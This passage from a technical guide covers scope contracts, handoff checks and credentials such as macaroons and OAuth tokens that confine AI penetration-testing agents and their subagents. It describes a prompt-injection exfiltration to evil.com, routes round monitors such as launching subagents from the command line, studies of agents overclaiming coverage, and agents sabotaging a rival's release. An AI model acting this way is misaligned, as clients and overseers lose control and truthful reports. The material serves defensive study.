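CodeWall works the same way, but Anderson lets the most specific entry win. Suppose a client excludes `*.billing.example.com` and allows `status.billing.example.com`. Anderson's rule lets the agent test the status page, while David and colleagues' contract forbids it until somebody narrows the exclusion. The contract is less convenient here, but its mistakes do less harm, because the operator can see and correct a refusal caused by an overly broad exclusion, while too broad a permission can lead the agent to attack billing.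 Because exclusions take precedence, an operator who adds a permission mid-test also can't reopen billing by accident.

The paper's own prohibitions on files and programs would matter only if the operator wanted to permit some of those actions, such as letting the agent read cached files. David and colleagues say that this needs explicit scope and permission rules for files. The operator would also have to narrow the file prohibition, because it covers all file access and would override the new permission.

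### Five requests

David and colleagues give a short sequence of requests. With the running example's contract, the first five come out like this:

| Proposed request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET `api.example.com/users` | Admitted | All conditions hold |
| HEAD `login.example.com/` | Admitted | All conditions hold |
| GET `api.example.com/admin` | Admitted | All conditions hold; the server replies with a redirect to `admin.example-corp.com` |
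| GET `admin.example-corp.com/` | Refused | Condition 1 |
| POST `api.example.com/login` | Refused | Condition 2 |

For the first request, the program finds `api.example.com` on port 443 in the compiled scope. GET is a permitted method, and no prohibition mentions this host. The history is empty, so the budget sum is 1 + 0, far below 10,000. The request declares no outgoing information, so condition 5 has nothing to check. The second request passes the same way, with a budget sum of 2.

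The third request is also fine, because its target is in scope and nobody can know in advance that the server will reply with a redirect. Following the redirect is a new event with a new target, `admin.example-corp.com`, which does not end in `.example.com`. The client may own that domain too, but a similar name doesn't prove it, as Anthropic's evaluations showed when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The agent can report the redirect, and the operator can ask the client whether to add the domain.

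The POST request carries SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a form, but the program refuses it only because of its method. If the agent put the same commands into the address of a GET request, all five conditions would hold and the program would allow it. The client wants this because the agent is supposed to try attacks on the shop.

In the paper's sequence, a page tricks the agent with hidden instructions, and the last step is a GET request to `evil.com` that carries the agent's findings in the address. The request fails condition 1, so the program doesn't need to recognise the trick. The same request to an in-scope host could pass, because condition 5 covers only declared information.

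### The 10,000th request

After these five proposals, the history contains three requests, because the program doesn't add refused requests to it. Later, when the history contains 9,999 requests, the agent proposes another GET to the shop. The sum is 1 + 9,999 = 10,000, which equals the limit, so the program admits the request. The next request would bring the sum to 10,001, so the program refuses it and every later request, however harmless.

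If the history holds 9,990 requests and a tool tries to send a batch of 20 valid ones, only the first 10 go out. Redirects within the scope also count toward the budget, because following one takes a second request.

Refused requests don't count against the agent's budget, so an agent could propose requests to billing indefinitely. Each proposal would still be a scope violation, but the history wouldn't show it, because it contains only the requests the program admitted. So the harness should log refusals separately and stop the agent after a certain number.

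### What the formal core leaves out

Each event has a time, but none of the five conditions uses it. The running example ends on Friday at 17:00 UTC, and the contract would still admit a GET request on Saturday. David and colleagues acknowledge that engagement windows matter in practice and leave them to an extension or a separate check. Dos Santos's authorisation rule has such a check, which in the notation above would be:

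`valid_from ≤ t ≤ valid_until`

The time must come from the harness, as it does in David and colleagues' model, so that an agent can't backdate a request.

The budget adds up the whole history, whereas a sliding rate limit counts only the recent part. For ten requests a second, the extra condition would be:

`1 + (number of requests in τ after t − 1 second) ≤ 10`

A program can compute both additions from the event and the history, but the paper's proofs don't cover them.

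The details of a network request don't include the path either, so this contract treats `/users` and `/admin` on the same host as the same target. CodeWall's sample exclusion, `example.com/admin/delete-all`, shows why a client might want to rule out a specific path. Some applications delete a record when anyone opens the right link, so an agent limited to GET requests can still change data. A client with such links needs an extra field for paths.

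The contract can't change during an engagement. David and colleagues suggest that a future version could accept updates backed by evidence a program can check, such as the operator's signature. Until then, a harness that moves from version 3 of the scope file to version 4 has to load a new contract. It should carry the history over, because starting with an empty one would give the agent another 10,000 requests.

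### When the rule itself is wrong

If someone leaves out a dot and allows `*example.com`, a simple pattern match would accept `notexample.com`, which belongs to a stranger. Every GET request to that site would meet all five conditions. David and colleagues prove that the admitted actions satisfy the contract if every action passes through the monitor, but the proof also holds for a contract with a typo. They state that the monitor enforces whatever the contract's author wrote.

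The operator can catch some of these mistakes by trying the rule on sample requests before the test and going through the answers with the client. Most people will notice "`notexample.com`: admitted" sooner than a missing dot in the rule. Dos Santos's list of cases is a good place to start. It includes unauthorised ports, aliases to outside hosts and addresses that change during the run. But the client has to supply the expected answers. In Dos Santos's list, the harness should refuse a newly discovered subdomain, which would be wrong for a client who allowed all subdomains.

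The samples should go through the actual harness, because a correct rule doesn't help if the software skips it. Dos Santos ran six checks on the authorisation controls of his own tool, NeuroSploit, and five came out as expected. In one of those five, the tool removed an unauthorised host from the agents' scope. But when he made an unauthorised host the main target of the test, NeuroSploit scanned it and logged the start as allowed, because the tested version never compared the main target with the authorisation.

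## Write the handoff contract

The compiled rule is in the harness, but a subagent has only the information in its handoff. The harness executes the tool call that starts the subagent, so it can check the call first and block it if something is missing. This works only if the call has structured fields, because software can't easily detect when a free-text handoff, like those in *AppSci-Bench*, omits an exclusion.

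### A call with required fields

In the running example, a call that assigns the shop to a subagent could look like this:

```yaml
task: "Look for exposed pages and unsafe URL parameters on the shop."
scope_ref:
  engagement: EX-2026-014
  version: 3
  sha256: "b1946ac9..."
exclude:
  hosts: ["billing.example.com"]
allow:
  hosts: ["shop.example.com"]
  methods: [GET, HEAD]
max_requests: 3000
expires: "2026-11-03T17:00:00Z"
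may_delegate: false
stop_when:
  refused_actions: 3
  server_errors_in_a_row: 20
  scope_file_changes: true
return: [findings, hosts_tested, not_tested, stop_reason]
```

These fields seem enough for the example, but another engagement might need more. Only the task field is free text. Like a note in the scope file, it may narrow what the other fields allow but never widen it. The call has no fields for ports or redirects, so the scope file's settings for those still apply.

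The scope reference identifies the exact file behind the handoff, so the harness can stop the subagent if the client issues a new version.

The engagement runs until Friday, but this handoff expires on Tuesday at 17:00 UTC. This prevents a subagent that the orchestrator no longer tracks from sending requests until Friday.

The stopping conditions are events the harness can count. Three refusals suggest that the subagent has lost track of its limits, and twenty server errors in a row may mean that the test is breaking the shop. An instruction like "Stop if anything looks wrong" would leave the decision to the model.

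If a field is missing, the harness starts nothing and returns an error naming the field, so the orchestrator can correct the call. This check only confirms that each field is present, so a call with an empty exclusion list still passes. The harness should therefore fill in the reference and the exclusions from the scope file, and let the orchestrator choose the task and how far to narrow the rest.

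### Copy, refer or rewrite

The restrictions can get into the subagent's context in three ways:

| Method | What the subagent reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The exact entries from the scope file | The copy goes out of date if the client changes the file |
| Reference | A version number and a hash | The model doesn't learn what is off limits unless it opens the file |
| Rewrite | The orchestrator's own wording | An exclusion disappears or turns into advice |

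A reference to the scope file is enough for the harness, which has the file. But a subagent that is given only "version 3" won't learn that billing is off limits until the harness blocks its first request there. Copying the scope rules into the contract alongside the reference lets the subagent see the limits in advance, and the hash shows when the copy is out of date.

Rewriting's one advantage is that it can spare the shop's subagent from reading the whole client file, which might list two hundred hosts. But the harness can do this mechanically, by copying only the entries for the shop and every exclusion. Sun and colleagues' office-task experiment also favours copying, but it compared records with summaries rather than complete calls with incomplete ones, so it can't show how much a required field would add.

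Rewriting a task can also hide what a subagent needs to know to refuse it. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful requests to orchestrators whose subagents saw only the text passed on to them. GPT-5 subagents fully carried out 37% of the tasks, though the orchestrator passed on the harmful intent intact in only 2%.

A real penetration test shows how hard it can be to tell which method a system uses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a test of a university's network by ARTEMIS, a system with a supervisor as the orchestrator. The operator's prompt contained the twelve address ranges, a login to use only within them, and a list of constraints. For instance, ARTEMIS had to keep everything it collected on its own machine, and to report but not trigger exploits that would disrupt the network.

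ARTEMIS first turns this prompt into a to-do list for the supervisor. When the supervisor delegates a task, a separate module writes a new system prompt for the subagent, with hints about tools and behaviour. The paper calls this step critical to keeping ARTEMIS in scope. But it includes none of the prompts the module wrote, so readers can't tell whether the subagents received the address ranges word for word, in paraphrase or only in part. The operator's prompt mentions subagents once, to say that they don't need to be told to connect to the test machine. It has no instruction for the supervisor to pass on the constraints.

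The researchers observed no activity outside the scope. That is encouraging, but a team member watched every session and could end it, the university's IT staff watched the network, and the results come from two 16-hour ARTEMIS runs. There was no comparison run without the prompt-writing module. The module may have kept the agents in scope, or the models may have stayed there because they had plenty to do among some 8,000 permitted hosts.

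Two other systems in the same test, Incalmo and MAPTA, accepted only a list of targets as input, so the operator had nowhere to put the constraints. This omission made no difference in the test, because MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled early. A handoff format with only a field for targets would have the same gap.

ARTEMIS's supervisor can also send follow-up messages to a running subagent. A message such as "try billing as well" would widen the assignment without a new call. The original contract should apply until the subagent finishes, and a wider assignment should require a new call that the harness checks from scratch.

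### The refinement rule

A complete handoff can still grant too much, so the harness has to compare it with the orchestrator's own contract. David and colleagues define the comparison in seven clauses. In their notation from the previous section, with a prime for the subagent's version, a contract `C′` refines `C` if all of these hold:

| Clause | In symbols | What the subagent could do without it |
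|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | `S′ ⊆ S` | Test `example.org` |
| 2. Permitted actions | `E′_allow ⊆ E_allow` | Send POST requests |
| 3. Prohibitions | `E_forbid ⊆ E′_forbid` | Test billing |
| 4. Budgets | `B′(r) ≤ B(r)` for every `r` | Send 50,000 requests |
| 5. Disclosure | `D′ ⊆ D` | Send findings to a new destination |
| 6. Resources | Every `r` in `Res` is also in `Res′` | Send requests that nobody counts |
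| 7. Accounting | `cost′ = cost` and `flows′ = flows` | Count a batch of 20 requests as one |

Clause 3 works the opposite way from clauses 1 and 2, because a longer list of prohibitions reduces what the subagent may do. Clauses 6 and 7 are easy to overlook. A limit of 3,000 requests means little if the subagent's contract doesn't track requests or counts them differently.

David and colleagues prove that any sequence of actions that satisfies `C′` also satisfies `C`. The proof takes one action at a time and goes through the five conditions for admitting it. Suppose the shop's subagent has sent 2,999 requests and proposes another GET request to the shop. Its own contract admits the request, and the parent contract must then admit it too:

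- The shop is in the subagent's scope, so by clause 1 it is in the parent's.
- By clause 2, the parent also permits GET.
- The subagent's contract doesn't forbid the request. By clause 3 it contains all the parent's prohibitions, so the parent doesn't forbid it either.
- The new total is 3,000. By clauses 6 and 7 the parent counts the same requests in the same way, and by clause 4 its limit is at least as high.
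- By clause 7 both contracts see the same declared information, and by clause 5 the parent permits every destination that the subagent's contract permits.

The same argument works for every action in the sequence. The researchers also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Each clause carries over from one level to the next, so if a subagent has its own subagents, the harness only needs to compare each contract with the one directly above it.

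The rule sometimes rejects a harmless handoff. For example, a call that allows only `shop.example.com` and lists no exclusions fails clause 3, even though a subagent confined to that host couldn't send a request to billing. Copying every exclusion into every handoff avoids the problem and takes little effort.

The rule also leaves out some of the fields in the call above, because the contract it compares doesn't include them. The harness must also check that the subagent's expiry is no later than the orchestrator's, that its stopping thresholds are no higher, and that it is allowed to delegate only if the orchestrator is.

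Comparing two contracts can be harder than checking an action against one, because the program has to decide whether every host that matches one pattern also matches another. That is easy for `shop.example.com` and `*.example.com`, but it can become difficult with elaborate path patterns. David and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a contract admits a given action. Their result doesn't extend to comparing two arbitrary contracts, which is a good reason to keep the patterns simple.

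### A handoff that drops two limits

Suppose the harness leaves every field to the orchestrator, which wants a survey of the client's login pages. Most of the call is in order, but this part is not:

```yaml
task: "Find every login page on the client's subdomains and test it."
allow:
  hosts: ["*.example.com"]
max_requests: 3000
```

This text no longer includes the billing exclusion or the method limit. A subagent starting from it would have no reason to treat billing's login page differently from the others, and would probably use POST to submit login forms.

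The check for required fields catches this version and returns the names of the two missing fields. The orchestrator tries again:

```yaml
task: "Find every login page on the client's subdomains and test it."
exclude:
  hosts: []
allow:
  hosts: ["*.example.com"]
  methods: [GET, HEAD, POST]
max_requests: 3000
```

Every field is now present, so only the refinement rule can stop the call. The call passes clause 1 because its hosts match the parent's, and it passes clause 4 with 3,000 requests. It fails clause 2 because the parent doesn't permit POST, and clause 3 because the parent forbids requests to billing and the call doesn't. The harness refuses the call again and names both entries.

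The harness could instead repair the call through composition, David and colleagues' term for combining two contracts into one that is at least as strict as either. The combined contract keeps only the hosts, actions and destinations that both contracts allow, includes every prohibition from each, and takes the lower limit for each budget. The repaired handoff would cover all subdomains except billing, allow only GET and HEAD, and set a limit of 3,000 requests. The researchers prove that any action satisfying the combined contract also satisfies both originals.

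The proof requires both contracts to track the same resources and count them in the same way. Suppose the engagement's contract counts requests, while the testing firm's standing policy counts megabytes. The combined contract takes its list of resources from whichever contract comes first, so if the engagement's contract came first, the megabyte limit would disappear. The firm can avoid this by having both contracts count requests and megabytes, with a very high limit on any resource a contract doesn't need to restrict.

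Repair is convenient, but refusing the call is better because it exposes the mistake before any traffic goes out. After a repair, the task would still tell the subagent to test login pages, so the subagent would waste effort on forms it isn't allowed to submit. The operator might also never learn that the orchestrator had lost the billing exclusion.

### Three subagents with 4,000 requests each

Now the orchestrator assigns the shop, the login service and the API to three subagents and allows each of them 4,000 requests. Each call passes clause 4, because 4,000 is less than the parent's limit of 10,000. But if each subagent has its own counter, the three can send 12,000 requests in total, 2,000 more than the client agreed to. ARTEMIS ran up to eight subagents at once, and eight with the same allowance could send 32,000.

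The theorem still holds, because it concerns a single history of actions. Each subagent's 4,000 requests satisfy the parent contract, but the merged history of all three violates it at the 10,001st request.

Composition doesn't help either, because it combines two contracts that apply to one history, and here several histories share one limit. It takes the lower of the two budgets, so combining two of the subagents' contracts gives a limit of 4,000 requests. If a harness applied that limit to a history shared by all three subagents, they would get only 4,000 requests in total.

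One solution is for the harness to subtract each allowance from the orchestrator's remaining budget, so after two handoffs of 4,000 requests, the third subagent can have at most 2,000. If the orchestrator has already sent 1,500 requests, only 500 remain for the third. This works even when the subagents run on separate machines that can't communicate. The drawback is that the API's subagent might finish after 600 requests while another runs out. The harness can return unused requests to the orchestrator, provided it relies on its own count of requests sent.

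The other solution is one counter shared by all subagents, which stops all traffic at 10,000 requests. This lets the subagents use the full budget, but one stuck in a loop can use it all. The harness has to check the counter and increase it in one step. Otherwise two subagents could both read 9,999 and both send a request.

A harness can also combine the shared counter with a cap for each subagent. David and colleagues' definitions allow this because every event records which agent proposed it. The contract could count requests from the shop's subagent as a separate resource, alongside the total.

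| Method | Limits for the subagents | Most they can send together | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the parent only | 4,000 each | 12,000 | Exceeds what the client agreed to |
| Divided budget | 4,000, 4,000 and 2,000 | 10,000 | Allowances can go unused |
| Shared counter | None | 10,000 | One subagent can use everything |
| Shared counter with caps | 4,000 each | 10,000 | A subagent that starts late may find little left |

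The shared counter with caps is the best choice when one harness handles all the traffic. Request rates also need a shared cap, because three subagents that each keep to ten requests a second can together send thirty a second.

### Whether to delegate at all

An operator can avoid handoff problems by banning handoffs. *ATOBench* prompts its penetration-testing agent to do all the work itself and not to "invoke, spawn, simulate, or delegate to" other agents. The agent's tool list also has no tool for starting a subagent. The ban keeps runs comparable so that the benchmark can compare how agents behave across them. The ban is not evidence that delegation leads to scope violations.

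The agent may also be able to get around the ban by using its command line to start another agent. David and colleagues prove that a system can start subagents and still satisfy its contract, as long as all actions still pass through the monitor after each such change. A subagent launched from the command line might avoid the monitor. When `may_delegate` is false, the harness should therefore withhold the delegation tool and also block the agent from launching subagents through the command line.

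Banning subagents probably makes an agent's work somewhat less thorough. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked six models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's source code or a set of mathematical proofs. They ran each model on each of five tasks 20 times with an instruction to use subagents and 20 times with an instruction not to, for 1,200 runs in all. The files contained planted defects.

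| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

A review is incomplete if the agent left at least one file unopened. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed to have covered everything or didn't disclose the gap. The two groups of incomplete reviews in the last row aren't really comparable, so the row is weaker evidence against delegation than it looks. Delegation turned many reviews that would have been incomplete into complete ones, and those that stayed incomplete may have been the harder cases. With delegation, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. Among reviews that admitted no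 gap, about 52% were incomplete without subagents and 31% with them. Honest admissions also fell, from 66 to 12.

Opening one more file in these file reviews could only help, but contacting one more host in a penetration test may be a violation. The reviews also had no limit like the 10,000 requests in the running example. Subagents can't raise that limit, although they may read the responses more carefully.

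Real penetration testing provides some evidence that subagents help. When ARTEMIS found something interesting in a scan, it immediately sent a subagent to investigate, whereas one human tester noted a vulnerable directory server and never returned to it. Using GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 in the university test, against 38.6 and 19.4 for two single-agent systems using the same model. But ARTEMIS also had better memory management and a module for checking findings, so the subagents can't account for all of the difference.

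Banning subagents is sensible for a test of one website, because one agent can keep track of the whole job. For a network with thousands of hosts, the extra coverage from delegating is probably worth the work of writing handoff contracts. The operator should make that choice explicitly, because models differ in what they do by default. When Smyth and colleagues left the choice open, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and the GPT models never used them.

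### What the subagent sends back

The contract also prescribes the form of the report, because a subagent's account of its work can be badly wrong. In one of the file reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had left 85 of them unopened. A penetration-testing subagent could similarly make a true report that it had "enumerated all subdomains" when it had tested only three.

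The `not_tested` field requires the subagent to report what it did not test, though it could still leave the field empty. The harness should therefore fill in `hosts_tested` from its own log and compare the two. The log shows which hosts the subagent contacted, but not how thoroughly it tested them. In the main part of the study, where agents could choose whether to delegate, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half the lines.

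An orchestrator may also repeat a subagent's mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Each finding should therefore include the request and response that support it, so the orchestrator can compare them with the log.

A subagent sometimes stops without delivering a report. Eight of 200 runs with two smaller models delivered no review at first, and in some of these the subagent's final message was that work was still under way. If the harness requires a `stop_reason`, it can reject such a message as incomplete. The orchestrator can also use this field to see whether the subagent finished, ran out of requests or reached a boundary.

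A subagent that reaches a boundary may have a good reason to go further. If the shop sends visitors to `login.example.com`, the orchestrator can issue a new handoff that includes that host, because the orchestrator's own contract covers it. It can't do that for `admin.example-corp.com`, which is outside that contract.

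## Limit each subagent's authority to its assignment

A handoff contract can forbid a subagent from contacting the billing system, but the subagent can still do so if its tools accept any host. The contract restricts traffic only when the subagent's access depends on it. One solution is to give each subagent a credential that covers only its assignment, and to configure the tools and the network to reject any request the credential doesn't cover. The orchestrator then needs a way to derive narrower credentials from its own, but not broader ones.

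### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential of this kind for cloud services, where the owner of a private photo might want to share that photo and nothing else. A macaroon is a list of conditions with a signature at the end. Anyone who holds one can add conditions but can't remove existing ones.

Suppose all the agents' web traffic leaves through a gateway, a program that the tester runs. The gateway keeps a secret key, K. It also uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next one:

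| Added by | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Identifier of this macaroon | `s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)` |
| Gateway | Host is under `*.example.com` and is not billing | `s1 = HMAC(s0, text)` |
| Gateway | Method is GET or HEAD | `s2 = HMAC(s1, text)` |
| Orchestrator | Host is `shop.example.com` | `s3 = HMAC(s2, text)` |
| Orchestrator | Time is before Tuesday 17:00 UTC | `s4 = HMAC(s3, text)` |

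The orchestrator receives the first three lines of text and `s2`. It adds its two conditions and gives the subagent all five lines and `s4`, but not the earlier codes.

On Tuesday at 10:00 the subagent sends a GET request for the shop, along with its macaroon. The gateway verifies it as follows:

1. It looks up K from the identifier and computes `s0`.
2. It checks that the host is under the client's domain and isn't billing, then computes `s1` from `s0` and the text of that condition.
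3. It checks the method, the shop condition and the time in the same way, computing `s2`, `s3` and `s4`.
4. It compares its own `s4` with the one in the macaroon. They match, so it forwards the request.

If the subagent tries to get around its conditions, the gateway refuses:

| What the subagent tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| A GET request to billing | The codes match, but two conditions are false |
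| Deleting the shop condition | The gateway computes a different final code |
| Deleting both of the orchestrator's conditions | The subagent would need `s2`, which it can't compute from `s4` |
| Adding "host is `billing.example.com`" | The host would have to be the shop and billing at once |
| Adding "time is before Friday" | The Tuesday condition still applies |

The gateway accepts only requests that satisfy every condition anyone has added to the macaroon, so it doesn't have to compare two contracts as the refinement rule requires. In the earlier faulty handoff, the orchestrator emptied the exclusion list and added POST. It could write the same text in a new condition, but the macaroon would still contain the gateway's first two conditions.

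A misspelt condition is harmless because the gateway can't confirm it and refuses the request, but a missing condition is more dangerous. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Old macaroons that don't restrict operations would then permit deletion, unless the service refuses the new operation by default. The gateway should therefore set the permitted hosts and methods before the orchestrator gets the macaroon.

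The subagent must also never see the orchestrator's macaroon. If both agents can read the folder where it is stored, the subagent can use it instead of its own narrower one. To enforce request budgets, the gateway has to keep a running total, because a signature can't track how many requests have been made. If the gateway counts by macaroon identifier, every subagent's requests go toward the orchestrator's limit.

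When one harness runs all the agents, it can keep the same information in a table without cryptography. Macaroons are more useful when subagents run on separate machines, because the orchestrator can narrow a credential without contacting the gateway.

### Ending a handoff early

A macaroon normally stops working when it expires. If it contains several expiry times, the earliest one counts, as Madden (2024) notes in slides on using macaroons with OAuth. If the client withdraws consent before then, the gateway can delete K, which disables every macaroon derived from it. To stop a single subagent, the gateway could instead keep a list of macaroons it no longer accepts.

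A macaroon can also include a condition that another service has to confirm. In the running example, the gateway could add "the client confirms that the engagement is still open". This condition contains a fresh key in two encrypted copies, one for the client's server and one for the gateway. The client's server checks the engagement and issues a second macaroon, signed with that key and valid for perhaps a minute. The subagent has to send both macaroons with each request. If the client stops issuing the second one, testing ends within a minute, even if the client can't reach the testing firm.

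Only the gateway can verify these macaroons, because verification requires K, and anyone who has K can forge one. The signatures in dos Santos's NeuroSploit have the same weakness. Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version that other parties could verify, but they favour HMAC for its speed. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds, and creating a new RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds. The difference could matter to a busy cloud service but would hardly affect a test with a dozen subagents.

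### OAuth tokens

Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. OAuth is a standard that many services already support. It lets an application act for a user with a token from an authorization server instead of the user's password. Two OAuth extensions are relevant to delegation.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The orchestrator would send its token to the authorization server, name the service and permissions the subagent needs, and get back a new token. In the specification's example, the new token is valid for one minute. The server may issue a narrower token, but the specification doesn't require it to, so the operator has to configure the server to do so.

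The new token can identify both the party that delegated the work and the agent now doing it, so the logs show which subagent acted. If that subagent delegates further, the token can also list the earlier agents, but services must ignore them when deciding on access. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, draft, June 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating this list, and proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, draft, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated agents across different kinds of OAuth token.

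Revocation is weaker with token exchange than with macaroons. The exchange creates no lasting link between the orchestrator's token and the subagent's, so revoking the first may leave the second working. Some implementations revoke both, but an operator can't assume this. Tokens that expire after one minute limit the damage.

Another problem arises when a token covers several hosts. Suppose the client allows POST on the API but not on the shop. A token request that names both hosts and both methods asks for every method on every host, so the exception disappears. The other extension, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, adds a parameter for more detailed permissions. It could keep the hosts apart like this:

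```json
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "pentest_http",
   "locations": ["https://shop.example.com"],
   "actions": ["GET", "HEAD"]},
  {"type": "pentest_http",
   "locations": ["https://api.example.com"],
   "actions": ["GET", "HEAD", "POST"]}
]
```

The type `pentest_http` is invented for this example. The standard has no machine-readable way to describe what a type means (Zehavi, 2026), so the harness and the authorization server would have to agree on the fields beforehand. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, addresses this gap.

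### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, published in October, keep each agent's authority in a table outside the model. The agent gets an identifier that it can't forge, and a monitor looks up the matching grant before it executes an action. The grant has seven fields, which could look like this for the shop's subagent:

| Field | Meaning | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
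| Holder | The agent that may use the grant | `shop-subagent` |
| Purpose | The task, as a path | `pentest/shop` |
| Labels | Kinds of data the agent may move | (none) |
| Operations | What it may do | GET, HEAD |
| Sinks | Where it may send data | `shop.example.com` |
| Depth | How many further levels of delegation are left | 0 |
| Revoked | Whether someone has cancelled the grant | no |

An agent can pass on a grant only if the new grant's purpose, labels, operations and sinks all fall within those of the agent's own grant and its depth is smaller. In the paper's example, an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send certain clauses to an outside address. The formatter's grant allows only one sink, the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the attempt to send the clauses.

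Because the monitor checks each field separately, the shop's subagent could send findings to the shop if a single grant had the label "findings" and listed both the shop and the operator's dashboard as sinks. The subagent therefore needs a separate grant for reporting to the dashboard. The purpose field is a weaker restriction than it appears, because the agent itself declares the purpose of each action.

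Cancelling a grant also disables every grant below it. This is useful when a queued subagent starts work after the operator has cancelled the job. The prototype doesn't implement expiry, so an operator would need to add a time field and check it against the orchestrator's.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on 45 attacks across five office workflows. It blocked all of them and allowed 45 harmless counterparts, though any correct implementation of the rule would do the same. Enforcement was needed because two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively.

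A more informative test had Qwen2.5-7B hold longer conversations in 90 runs, 45 of which included attacks. Without the monitor, confidential data leaked in 38 of the attacked runs. With it, data leaked in 9, and the agents completed all 45 attack-free runs. All nine leaks came from a code-review task, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. The monitor doesn't inspect message content, so it can't stop an agent from putting a secret in a permitted comment. A penetration-testing agent could leak a finding the same way if the shop has a public review page.

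In a scripted comparison, a plain list of permitted destinations had the same 20% leak rate as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard's extra fields let it block ten other cases that the list allowed. In five, a worker acted after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five, it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. But narrowing can't correct a scope file that allows too much from the start. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the original grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

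### Delegation as a graph

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) represents authority as relations between people, agents, sessions and resources. An agent may open a resource if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that resource and it has an active session in the resource's scope. In the paper, a scope is a group of resources, such as a project.

Suppose Osei, the client's head of IT security, has access to the shop and billing records. She delegates to the orchestrator until Friday, and the orchestrator delegates to a subagent until an agreed time on Tuesday. The subagent's session is scoped to the shop, so the subagent can open the shop's records but not billing's.

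If Osei removes her delegation to the orchestrator, both agents lose access at the next check, and no tokens need to be revoked. However, if another employee with access to the shop has also delegated to the subagent, the subagent keeps its access through that delegation. An operator who wants to stop an agent should therefore also end its session.

The framework limits a subagent to what the person at the top of the chain may do, which is weaker than limiting it to what the orchestrator may do. If someone mistakenly gives the subagent a session covering billing, it can open billing's records because Osei can, even when the orchestrator can't. Ibrahim and Li let the policy's designer define when one scope is narrower than another. The program that creates sessions would therefore have to compare each new scope with the orchestrator's.

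Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent gets access without a valid chain and a matching session. They also timed access checks on 13 synthetic datasets, modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, though the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as it did without the added relations. They didn't test any agents, and their example of a malicious document that fails to make an agent push code is only a worked illustration.

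### What a credential can't control

All these designs assume that the service an agent contacts will check the credential, but a third party's web server doesn't check the tester's macaroons and will answer the agent's request with or without one. Even inside the scope, the agent's job is to find ways in that don't require permission. Credentials can therefore limit the agent's use of the tester's own tools and network, and of any accounts the client has set up for the test, but they can't make the targets themselves enforce those limits.

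| What the shop's subagent does | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Uses the harness's scanner on billing | The scanner checks the credential and refuses |
| Uses the client's test login on billing | The client issues a login that works only on the shop |
| Contacts billing directly from its command line | The network blocks all traffic that doesn't go through the gateway |
| Finds a billing password on the shop and tries it | The gateway refuses the host, although the password is valid |
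| Takes over the shop's server and attacks billing from there | Only the client's network can block the traffic |

Tran-Truong and colleagues also require a network rule that prevents agents from opening their own connections. A narrower credential wouldn't have helped in the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July, because the models could reach the internet without one.

The last case in the table is harder to block because the gateway receives only permitted requests to the shop, but one of them may contain a command that makes the shop's server connect to billing. The running example's limit to GET and HEAD doesn't prevent this, because a GET request can carry such a command. Before the test, the operator should ask the client whether the shop's server can reach billing, and have the client block that route if possible.

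### Two agents with more access than they need

Kanchi's simulations show how agents act when their permissions are wider than their assignments, and what changes when a program enforces the assignments. In the main experiment, described earlier, two agents running on the same model each manage a software release. Each agent's account can cancel or restart the other's release. If one agent cancels one of the other's jobs, the other's score falls from 100 to 0.

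Kanchi varied three conditions. The agents were rewarded either for their own results or for how their results compared with each other's. The harness either listed the action against the other release as an option or left it out, and it either stated or omitted what the action would achieve. Each model ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations.

In the competitive version, an agent with score A receives 50 + (A − B)/2, where B is the other agent's score. An agent losing 0 to 100 receives 0, but if it cancels the other agent's job, both scores are 0 and it receives 50.

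The table shows the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with the other release:

| Payment | Action against the other release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed, effect stated or not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
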